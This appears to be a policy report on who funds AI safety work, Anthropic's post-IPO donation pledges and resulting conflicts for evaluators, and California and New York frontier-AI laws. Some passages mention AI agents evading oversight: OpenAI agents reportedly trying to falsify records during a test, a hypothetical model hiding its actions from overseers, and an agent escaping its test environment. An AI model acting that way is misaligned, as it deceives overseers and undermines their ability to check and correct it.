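Philanthropists give far less to work on AI's present harms than to AI safety. The largest recent American commitment comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that promised $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation, one of its members. That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit to AI safety and related work in 2026. The true gap is probably wider, because the $500 million also covers education and the arts and includes the foundations' own grants, some of which they might have made anyway.

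The first grants from the coalition's shared fund were small. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $8 million for 12 organisations, with another $10 million to be awarded through an open call. DAIR (Gebru's research institute) and the AI Now Institute each received $500,000, and the MacArthur Foundation separately gave AI Now $2 million. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution was 20 times the total of those 12 grants.

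European sums are smaller still. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that the fund raised €10 million in 18 months and has awarded €13.6 million since 2020. In 2025 it offered grants for holding people who misuse AI to account, and it funded 15 of the 325 proposals it received. Many people evidently want to do this work and can't get paid for it, but that doesn't mean the money went to AI safety instead.

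AI safety could draw money away from AI ethics only if the same donors were choosing between the two, and there is little sign that they are. AI safety depends heavily on Moskovitz and Tallinn, and neither man's foundations belong to Humanity AI. The European fund's donors include the Hewlett, Mozilla and Oak foundations. The Packard Foundation is an exception, since it belongs to Humanity AI and was also an early donor to a safety research fund that four AI companies set up in 2023. Older donors to AI ethics did not abandon it when extinction became a popular subject. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years and DAIR $1.1 million over two. Both grants were larger per year than Ford's earlier grants to the same groups.

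Displacement could still happen earlier, when a newly rich donor first chooses a cause. Jecker and colleagues argue that talk of catastrophe steers investors towards people who study existential threats. Someone who might have supported a digital rights group could hear about superintelligence first and fund safety research instead. Nobody seems to have counted such cases, and grant records wouldn't reveal them.

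The supply of researchers matters as much as money. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used keywords and a language model to find and classify 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 44.6% were purely about safety, 45.9% were purely about ethics, and the rest covered both. Safety had not displaced ethics at these conferences, but the balance is partly due to two of the 12 specialising in ethics.

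Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. This suggests that the two fields have separate groups of researchers, more than that safety is drawing people away from the other field. But 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so many could switch if funding shifted. Roytburg and Miller didn't analyse citations, which they considered a noisy measure, so their study can't show whether researchers in each field read the other's work.

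### Global poverty

If Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI safety, the money probably wouldn't go to research on algorithmic bias. Its staff compare AI with problems such as pandemics, malaria and factory farming, so those are the causes most likely to have lost funding to AI safety.

GiveWell's charities have not lost out in absolute terms, since the funder's giving to them also surged in 2026. But it might have given them more if it had not funded AI. Suppose that half of the $1 billion for AI would otherwise have gone to those charities. At about $4,100 a life, that money would have saved about 120,000 lives. Effective altruists who favour the AI grants can argue that the reduction in risk outweighs this loss, but they have to acknowledge the loss. The true figure could be much lower, because GiveWell's best opportunities may run out of room for more money and the funder expects some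 of its future money to come from the AI boom.

The displacement is much easier to see in careers. 80,000 Hours conceded that its turn to AI would leave other causes more neglected. It is harder to judge how much global health suffers, since its large programmes need few of the movement's members. The loss may be in organisations that nobody starts. If the people who would have founded the next GiveWell go into AI safety instead, the loss won't show up in spending figures for years.

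### Does talk of AGI blur responsibility?

Some critics worry more about which questions people ask than about money. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the European nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp accept that AI has long-term risks but object to treating AGI as inevitable. They argue that this assumption leads people to debate how to align AGI with human values instead of asking what kinds of AI they want, who should develop it and under what limits.

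Müller and Spielkamp also think that fear of extinction is convenient for companies, which keep profiting as long as AI stays under control and won't need profits if it escapes. A company can therefore fund safety research and look responsible while neglecting the problem of chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions.

Their first objection applies better to company executives than to many people who fear extinction. Some of those people campaign for a pause because they think governments can still stop AGI. The argument about profits has also become weaker, because California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack means that a loss of control too small to end the world could cost OpenAI money now.

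Müller and Spielkamp's most ambitious claim is that the two agendas can't coexist as equals, because "one framework is designed to override the other." Any violation of rights today looks small next to trillions of future lives. This fairly describes strong longtermism, but not the movement's largest funder or the case for AI safety that counts only people alive now.

Müller and Spielkamp also suggest a reason for longtermists to care about present harms. Human rights violations could erode democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate against a threat to everyone's survival. They call this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, but don't estimate the probability of either. They also suspect a bias against such complicated paths, though they acknowledge that this needs more research. Since longtermists accept rough guesses about superintelligence, they have little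 excuse for not making a rough guess about this risk too.

### Rules that serve both concerns

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) argues that people often mistake a range of opinions for two hostile camps. It traces many of the disputes to different estimates of how likely AI is to escape human control. People on both sides blame competitive pressure and weak accountability for the harms they fear, and support many of the same policies.

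A law requiring serious AI incidents to be reported could cover both a hiring system that rejects disabled applicants and an agent that breaks out of its test environment. Public incident databases rely heavily on news stories, as Allaham and colleagues point out, so they miss failures that no journalist hears about. But if the law defines "serious" as causing deaths or large financial losses, years of quiet discrimination might never qualify.

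Independent audits could also serve both sides, though they would need different evidence for each. Auditors looking for discrimination need records of decisions about real people, which exist only once a system is in use, while those looking for dangerous abilities need the model before its release. The methods overlap more. Roytburg and Miller suggest that techniques safety researchers use to examine a model's inner workings could help auditors trace bias. They also propose tests that a model would pass only if it both resisted misuse and treated different groups fairly.

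Liability can apply to both kinds of harm too, but it works worst when the harm is hidden or very large. A job applicant may never learn that an algorithm rejected her, in which case she can't sue, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions. People worried about discrimination therefore need disclosure rules as well as liability, and people worried about catastrophe need limits that apply before a model's release.

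### Where the two sides want different rules

The sides disagree more about which systems to regulate. The $100 million training-cost threshold in California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 makes sense if the fear is a machine more capable than any before it. But the system involved in the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, was far too cheap to fall under such a rule. A law to prevent a repeat has to cover systems based on how they affect people, regardless of what they cost to build.

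Openness is another source of conflict. Researchers who study bias often want companies to publish their models and training data so that anyone can examine them. Someone who fears that terrorists will use a model to make a pathogen may want the company to keep it private. Giving access only to approved researchers would partly satisfy both, but someone would have the power to decide whom to approve.

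People who focus on extreme risks and people who focus on present harms also disagree about pausing AI development. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and over 30,000 people signed it. According to Bristow and colleagues, researchers who work on AI's effects on society objected that the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks and too little to harms the industry was already causing. A pause on new models would not help people harmed by existing ones, though it might give regulators time to catch up.

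Even where both sides want the same law, they may compete over its enforcement. A regulator with 20 inspectors has to divide them between examining hiring software and examining the most capable new models. Lawmakers could give each job its own budget, so that the regulator doesn't move every inspector off discrimination cases when an alarming new model appears.

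## Who pays for AI safety work, and whether it can be independent

Most of the money for AI safety in 2026 comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune began with Facebook. That may soon change because Anthropic's stock market listing in November made its founders and employees very rich on paper, and many of them have promised to give shares away. Some of the nonprofits these donors are likely to support also judge how safe Anthropic's models are.

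### The funders in 2026

Manifund estimates what each AI safety funder gives. As of 1 November, it expected these amounts for the year:

| Funder | Expected in 2026 | What kind of funder it is |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Mainly gives away Moskovitz and Tuna's money |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | A nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Advises wealthy donors and runs funds for them |
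| Macroscopic | $100 million | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | Pools money from more than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Distributes money from Tallinn and Moskovitz |
| Seven smaller funders | $138 million | Various |

Coefficient Giving's share of the $1.85 billion total is about 54%, down from 72% in 2025. Its giving more than doubled, but other funders' giving grew faster.

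The total counts some money twice. For example, Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders. The error is probably small, since leaving out all seven smaller funders would lower the total by only 7%.

The two largest figures are less certain. Manifund describes Coefficient's billion as money for all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, although Coefficient expects to commit that much to AI alone. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it hadn't published a list.

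Manifund doesn't count governments, AI companies' own safety research or foundations that work on other problems with AI. Humanity AI, a $500 million coalition, prioritises democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025).

Coefficient has acknowledged that its share of the field is too large. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient published an appeal in October 2025 for other funders to join in and correct its "blind spots".

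### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and began trading on 19 November. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including staff options and restricted shares, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Some reports count only shares that already exist. At the end of its first day, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion by that count, or $1.8 trillion with the staff shares included, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

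CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that Anthropic's share price later fell to $73.85 on 25 November and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December. The value of every pledge made in shares changed with it.

| Promise | Value at $83 | Value at $122.18 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge to give 80% of their equity | $112 billion | $165 billion | Voluntary and revocable |
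| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, nearly 850 million shares | $71 billion | $104 billion | Anthropic owns the fund |
| Shares reserved to match employees' gifts, over 550 million | $46 billion | $67 billion | Due only when employees give |
| Employees' own pledges (estimate) | $20 billion | $30 billion | Most shares not transferable until spring |

The $112 billion figure comes from an Associated Press story carried by KSL and implies that the seven founders own shares worth $140 billion. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) puts their stake at nearly $150 billion, which would bring the pledge closer to $120 billion. In March, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer estimated the same pledge at about $38 billion. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, in Dagens PS, points out that the founders can also change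 their minds.

The other share counts come from UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch analysis. The figure of 550 million shares comes from Anthropic's prospectus and covers pledges employees made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimated the employees' own pledges at $23 billion when shares cost about $95.

Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The promises in the table total about 17% of the company's value at the offering price. Later pledges could account for the difference.

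The Public Benefit Fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, so the shares it holds have not yet gone to any charity. RTTNews' *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reports that the plan needed shareholders' approval, and that Anthropic says it won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. The board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises by half. It could next do so at about $124.50 a share, less than 2% above the December record. Anthropic has mentioned research on AI's effects on workers, gifts to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people as possible uses, so the fund may do little for AI safety.

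Employees' gifts matter more here because employees choose the recipients. About half the staff take part in Anthropic's matching scheme. The company matches gifts of shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of this money will go to AI safety and groups linked to effective altruism.

Little of this money can arrive before spring 2027, when many employees will first be able to sell or give away most of their shares. TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (2026) reports that insiders other than the founders could sell up to 10% on the first day. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering itself. At $83 each, those shares were worth $1.9 billion, slightly more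 than all the funders on Manifund's list together expect to give in 2026. How much of that the founders will donate is not public.

Employee gifts are not unique to Anthropic. In late 2025, OpenAI let current and former staff donate shares after a delay of about 18 months that frustrated many of them, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025).

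Philanthropic funding for AI safety could soon grow sharply. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together had $370 billion to give. If they gave 10% a year, that would be $37 billion. If a twentieth of that went to AI safety, it would match everything on Manifund's list, and more than half of the field's philanthropic money would then come from shares in two of the companies the field is supposed to make safer.

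### How money can bias work without anyone giving orders

A donor who holds Anthropic shares gains when the company does well, even if she plans to keep nothing. Suppose an employee pledges shares worth $1 million to a charity that buys malaria nets, and Anthropic adds three times as much. If the share price falls by 10%, the charity loses $400,000, enough to save about a hundred lives by GiveWell's estimate. The employee could believe that a harsh report on Anthropic's models would lead to more deaths by lowering the share price, which gives her an unselfish motive to doubt the report.

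Donors may also prefer research that a company can use. Karnofsky has argued for helping "companies do more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down." This is a reasonable position, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful one. But a donor who accepts this argument will tend to fund tests and technical fixes, and avoid groups that want to stop the company from training its next model. One member of the movement's forum predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them."

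Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A refusal is weak evidence of that, because Coefficient might think protests don't work, or that they put off the officials it wants to persuade. Transformer expects Anthropic's new donors to avoid groups like PauseAI US too, but also groups that lobby for less regulation.

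Jaan Tallinn's giving is evidence against a simple link between what funders invest in and what their grants support. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, but his stated priorities include speed limits for AI development, veto committees and off-switches, all of which could cost Anthropic money. He is providing $34 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants.

Grantees may censor themselves, like the researchers who would criticise the movement only anonymously. Their caution is rational, because a researcher who offends a funder that provides 54% of the field's funding can't easily find another, particularly when the other funders ask the same people for advice.

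In October, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation of a grant to a researcher because the researcher had made public statements that it called "objectionable". The company that runs its grant rounds also says it won't recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. A funder can have good reasons for such rules, but a grantee planning a blunt attack on an AI company might be unsure whether it would break them.

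Job prospects can have a similar effect. Hill, a platform that tracks shares in private companies, estimated that at the offering price about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees held shares worth more than $1 million, and about 2,800 held more than $10 million. A nonprofit researcher who reviews Anthropic's models might hope to work there one day, and that hope could affect how she words a doubtful finding even if nobody offers her a job. But people who move between companies and evaluators also learn where problems are likely to be, so banning such moves would make evaluations worse in another way.

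Total funding may also fall when it is most needed. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. If those valuations collapsed, donors would have less to give just when companies short of money might be cutting their own safety teams.

### An evaluator that owns Anthropic shares

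Suppose a nonprofit evaluator has an endowment of $100 million. Anthropic employees donated $80 million of it in company shares, valued at the offering price, and the other $20 million is in cash. The evaluator spends 5% of the endowment each year, or $5 million.

Suppose the evaluator's researchers find that a new Claude model can hide what it is doing from its overseers. If they publish, Anthropic will have to delay the model, and its share price will fall by 5%. The evaluator would then lose $4 million, or 80% of a year's spending. Under its spending rule, it would have to cut its budget by $200,000 a year, perhaps one researcher's salary. An honest director could accept that cut, but it could still lead her to ask for one more round of checks before publishing.

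Ordinary movements in the share price would matter much more. Between 25 November and 3 December, the value of the evaluator's shares would have risen from $71 million to $118 million, and the amount it could spend annually from $4.6 million to $6.9 million. If it hired staff based on the higher figure, their jobs would depend on Anthropic's continued success.

The evaluator could avoid most of this by selling the shares as soon as it got them, but it would still have a financial interest in future gifts. If employees gave it $10 million of shares every year, a 5% fall in the price would reduce the next gift by $500,000. That is an eighth of what it would lose by keeping the shares, but it would recur each year the price stayed low.

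The OpenAI Foundation is in a similar position on a much larger scale. The Paypers reports that OpenAI wants investors to value it at $1.25 trillion. If the foundation owned a fifth of the company at that price, a 1% fall in the valuation would cost it $2.5 billion, ten times what Manifund expects the foundation to spend on AI safety in 2026. The foundation can't realistically sell quickly, because few buyers could take such a large stake, and it also holds the stake to influence OpenAI.

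### People with more than one role

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, its president. He led the February 2026 rewrite of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it assesses dangerous models. The policy recommends that outside bodies review companies' safety claims and requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's employees have many friends in AI safety and could become "a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do these reviews.

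Neil Buddy Shah chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* He used to be a managing director at GiveWell. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, was one of the first trustees in 2023. Anthropic says that trustees own none of its shares and are paid only for their time and service.

After leaving OpenAI, Paul Christiano founded the research group from which METR grew, served briefly as one of Anthropic's trustees, and left that role to join the US government's AI safety institute. More recently, the OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on AI and disease.

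The field is small, and none of these ties shows that anyone changed a grant or an evaluation, but few of the people who could check Anthropic have no ties to it. The trust is also a weaker check than its role in choosing directors suggests. The founders have 50.1% of the votes on some matters, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees could overrule the trust. Ordinary shareholders will have no say in how the company is run, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

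According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, experts think Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test would come when providing that benefit became costly.

### Safeguards and their gaps

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from it, a spokesperson told The New York Times. They therefore gain nothing when Coefficient Giving funds a policy that helps Anthropic. But the couple have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell who controls the shares, when they might be sold, or whether the proceeds will pay for AI safety work.

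Coefficient has a better rule for its own investments. In October 2026 it said that when it invests in an AI or biosecurity company, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. It expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Anyone can see where the shares went. The foundation will have a financial interest in AI companies, but that interest can't distort an evaluation because the foundation buys bed nets and doesn't assess AI models.

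Coefficient has sometimes been very open about personal ties, as in its disclosures about the 2017 grant to OpenAI, but its current records are less complete. Its public grants database omits the $160 million for Resolution and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, although Coefficient has announced both elsewhere. It also doesn't seem to publish who has stepped aside from which decisions because of a conflict of interest. Without this information, outsiders can't check whether the people with the closest ties to Anthropic stay out of decisions on grants that affect it.

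Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". The rules on shares support his claim, though Coefficient also invites gifts of more than $250,000 a year from other donors. If gifts from Anthropic's employees become a large part of its income, Coefficient will need to disclose how much they give and whether they influence its AI grants.

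METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. This rule would still let it accept money from an ordinary Anthropic engineer with $20 million in shares. METR told Transformer that it has been much stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. It could close the gap by putting that stricter practice in writing.

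Other groups have looser rules or none that they publish. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. Transformer found no published policy on gifts from AI company employees at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation. A funder with a strict rule can still be large. The Astralis Foundation accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, and planned to reach about $100 million in 2026.

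Funders outside the movement have also owned Anthropic shares. Omidyar Network announced that it had joined the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation to buy just under 50,000 shares from FTX's bankruptcy estate. Ford also funds some of the AI industry's strongest critics. Its stake creates little conflict of interest because it is tiny compared with Ford's endowment. Still, any rule against such holdings should apply to Ford as well as to effective altruists.

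Companies can also pay evaluators directly. Anthropic said in September that it and the consultancy Accenture expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in embedded evaluation. Accenture doesn't need grants from effective altruists, but it has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy, because its engineers are also training with Anthropic to help businesses use Claude. Accountancy firms have the same problem when they sell advice to companies whose books they audit.

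Public money would avoid most of these conflicts, but there is little of it, and some is mixed with company money. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million for research, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among its backers. Berger also noted that the American and British institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

Governments could charge AI companies a levy and let a public body decide who gets the money. A 0.5% levy on Anthropic's revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised about $85 million. That is more than twice the $36.6 million that Coefficient granted Redwood in November 2025. The public body would still have some interest in the industry's growth, since its income would rise with the industry's revenue. But Anthropic couldn't punish an evaluator by moving that evaluator's funding to another one.

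### Grantees who criticise Anthropic

Some recipients of money from people with ties to Anthropic criticise the company in public, which is some evidence that the money doesn't silence them. In May 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its security requirements about a week before announcing that it was applying them. Coefficient awarded Redwood the $36.6 million six months later, so Redwood evidently didn't lose its largest donor over the criticism.

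Moskovitz and Tallinn, both early investors in Anthropic, provide much of the money for Lightcone Commons, a new fund that pays evaluators to help decide which projects get grants. Some of its evaluators are people whom donors would be unlikely to choose if they wanted to protect Anthropic. One is Mowshowitz, who wrote after reading Anthropic's prospectus that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He also thought its trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Two others, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, want governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

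Transformer is another example. Its main funder is Coefficient, and its article about Anthropic's wealth discussed the risk that donations would make AI safety groups less critical of the company. The article also disclosed Transformer's funding, so readers could take that into account.

These cases are good evidence against the claim that the movement's money buys silence, but weaker evidence against subtler bias, because nobody can count the criticisms people decided not to make. Writing a critical post is also easier than delivering an evaluation that delays a product worth billions of dollars. No public case seems to show a nonprofit delaying an Anthropic product this way and then getting another grant from the company's shareholders.

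Funders could test for bias by giving two teams the same access to the same model, with one team paid by donors who own AI shares and the other by a government or a foundation that owns none. The teams would work separately and publish their findings on the same day. If the team paid by AI shareholders consistently reported fewer serious problems across a dozen models, that would be much better evidence of bias than a list of friendships and marriages.

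## Whose interests the movement's policy work has served

Critics say that fear of catastrophe has led effective altruists to support rules that protect big AI companies from smaller rivals. Public records offer a way to test this because they show who backed each bill, who opposed it and what changed before the final vote. If the simplest form of the claim is right, the biggest companies should have supported the bills, small developers should have borne most of the cost, and amendments should have shifted more of it onto them.

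### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered companies that spent $100 million training an AI model or $10 million modifying one, according to Andrews in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. It would have required these companies to adopt a safety protocol before training and to be able to shut a model down, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* also lists requirements for annual audits and for incident reports within 72 hours.

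According to the law firm Pillsbury, the penalty for a first violation could be up to 10% of what the developer had spent on computing power to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $100 million of computing power, that is at most $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one.

Two of the bill's three sponsors had ties to effective altruism's donors. One was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy funded, as Fortune (2024) reported. The second was Encode Justice, a youth group now called Encode, which takes money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The third, Economic Security California Action, works on economic inequality. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, dismissed a list of the bill's supporters as "EA just doing EA things."

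OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Elon Musk supported it, although his AI company was then a newcomer trying to catch up. Under the simplest form of the claim, established companies would have supported the bill and challengers would have opposed it, which is nearly the reverse of what happened.

Anthropic took a position in between. It offered to support the bill if Wiener made changes, such as dropping a proposed state agency and mostly limiting lawsuits to cases where harm had already occurred. Wiener accepted several of its requests. The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records that Dario Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but added that "we are not certain of this". Newsom vetoed the bill in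 September 2024, partly because he thought it might create a false sense of security by overlooking smaller models.

### Would it have hurt startups?

Opponents of SB 1047 often argued on behalf of small companies. The computer scientist Andrew Ng told the broadcaster KQED that startups would have to hire lawyers, auditors and consultants to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, claims that the bill discriminated against startups by treating new "frontier" models more strictly than "derivative" ones, which it says large companies favour.

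The bill would have covered few startups. Hardly any can spend $100 million training a model, so most build on one that somebody else trained. A startup that spent $2 million adapting a model would have been well below the $10 million threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also pointed out in its analysis that the bill created no licensing system, which is the kind of rule most likely to keep new companies out.

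The better objection was that developers might stop publishing open models if they feared being sued over what strangers did with them. Startups and universities that rely on those models would then lose their cheapest starting point. CalChamber (2024), California's main business lobby, quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, who made a similar argument about open science. It also cited a statement by researchers at nine universities who expected harm to the state's economy in return for "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits".

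A size threshold can't rule out this indirect harm. But OpenAI and Google opposed the bill even though they might have gained if open models had become scarcer, so they evidently didn't expect to gain enough to make up for the bill's duties.

### What survived in SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with Senate Bill 53, which followed a report by experts whom Newsom had appointed after the veto. Newsom signed it that September. The law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a "framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also bars them from punishing certain employees who report dangers.

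Developers have to publish and follow safety rules, but they write the rules themselves and can change them at any time if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. To reassure legislators, the sponsors told them that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". By that description, the law adds very little to what a careful company already does. It still helps the public, because a company that quietly breaks its own safety policy can now be fined.

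The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists what Wiener gave up to satisfy opponents. Among other things, he

- dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- removed contractors from the protections for whistleblowers
- let companies keep assessments of models they use internally out of public view
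- narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

A $1 million fine is small for the companies concerned. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, so it took in $1 million about every 16 minutes. The state's enforcement resources are also modest. Its Department of Justice expected to need eight staff, at about $2 million a year, to handle reports, investigate and enforce the law.

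The Hugging Face hack shows why the definition of an incident matters. The committee's analysis lists four kinds of incident. Three require death, injury or a disaster that seriously harms more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, and there is no sign that the hack caused any of these. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents did try to falsify their records. But the law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, and these agents were taking a cybersecurity test, so OpenAI's lawyers could at least argue that it had nothing to report. The broader definition that Wiener gave up might have made that argument harder.

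The law's supporters included Redwood Research, the Future of Life Institute and other AI safety groups, but also the state's main union federation, Common Sense Media and Oakland Privacy. Its opponents were mostly business lobbies, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. Anthropic announced its support on 8 September 2025, three days after the narrower text appeared. The timing suggests that Anthropic preferred a light law, but doesn't show that it asked for the cuts.

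### Who falls under the thresholds

SB 53 covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which according to Wiener's office means spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains such a model has to publish a short report, but not a safety framework.

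Wiener raised the revenue threshold from the original $100 million to meet opponents' concerns. An established company that wanted to burden its smaller rivals would have preferred the lower figure, which covered companies with revenue of $200 million or $300 million. The increase is some of the clearest evidence against the simplest form of the claim.

Among the companies above the threshold, the smallest still pay the largest share of their revenue to comply. If compliance costs $3 million a year, that is 0.6% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.006% for one with $50 billion. A company approaching $500 million therefore has a small reason to worry about growing past it. But a business that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on one model is unlikely to fail because of a $3 million bill.

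If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years, so a fixed computing threshold will gradually cover smaller companies. The revenue test keeps the heavier duties from applying to those companies. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but the legislature has to approve them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer directly, which would have been quicker.

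### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on training and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Encode supported it. Jack Clark of Anthropic said the fines could endanger smaller companies, although the $100 million threshold exempted nearly all of them.

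Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislative leaders agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The agreed version dropped the ban on dangerous releases, adopted the $500 million revenue threshold and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It is stricter than California's law in some respects, since companies must report incidents within 72 hours and a new office at the state's financial regulator will oversee them. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the act, which takes effect in January 2027.

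As in California, the movement's allies asked for a law that could stop the release of an AI model and got one that mainly requires disclosure. The companies grew more supportive of the legislation as its requirements were reduced.

### The fight over state laws

These concessions may not satisfy the part of the industry that wants Congress to override ("pre-empt") state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump returned to the idea, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework for overriding state rules. The nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a political network backed by AI investors, urged Congress to adopt the framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

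*'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic supports the laws in New York and California. Meta set up its own super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), partly to resist state rules, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). Encode and other safety groups campaigned against the 2025 ban.

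Supporters of pre-emption say that a small company would struggle to follow fifty different sets of rules. That is a fair argument against laws that can apply to any business, such as those on hiring software. It is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which closely resemble each other and impose most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

A national law could also be stricter than the state laws it replaced, in which case companies that want lighter rules would not gain from pre-emption. If Congress overrode the state laws without adding comparable duties, the largest developers would save money, and the public would lose the few disclosures those laws require.

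| Measure | Groups tied to the movement's donors | Companies | Main change | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
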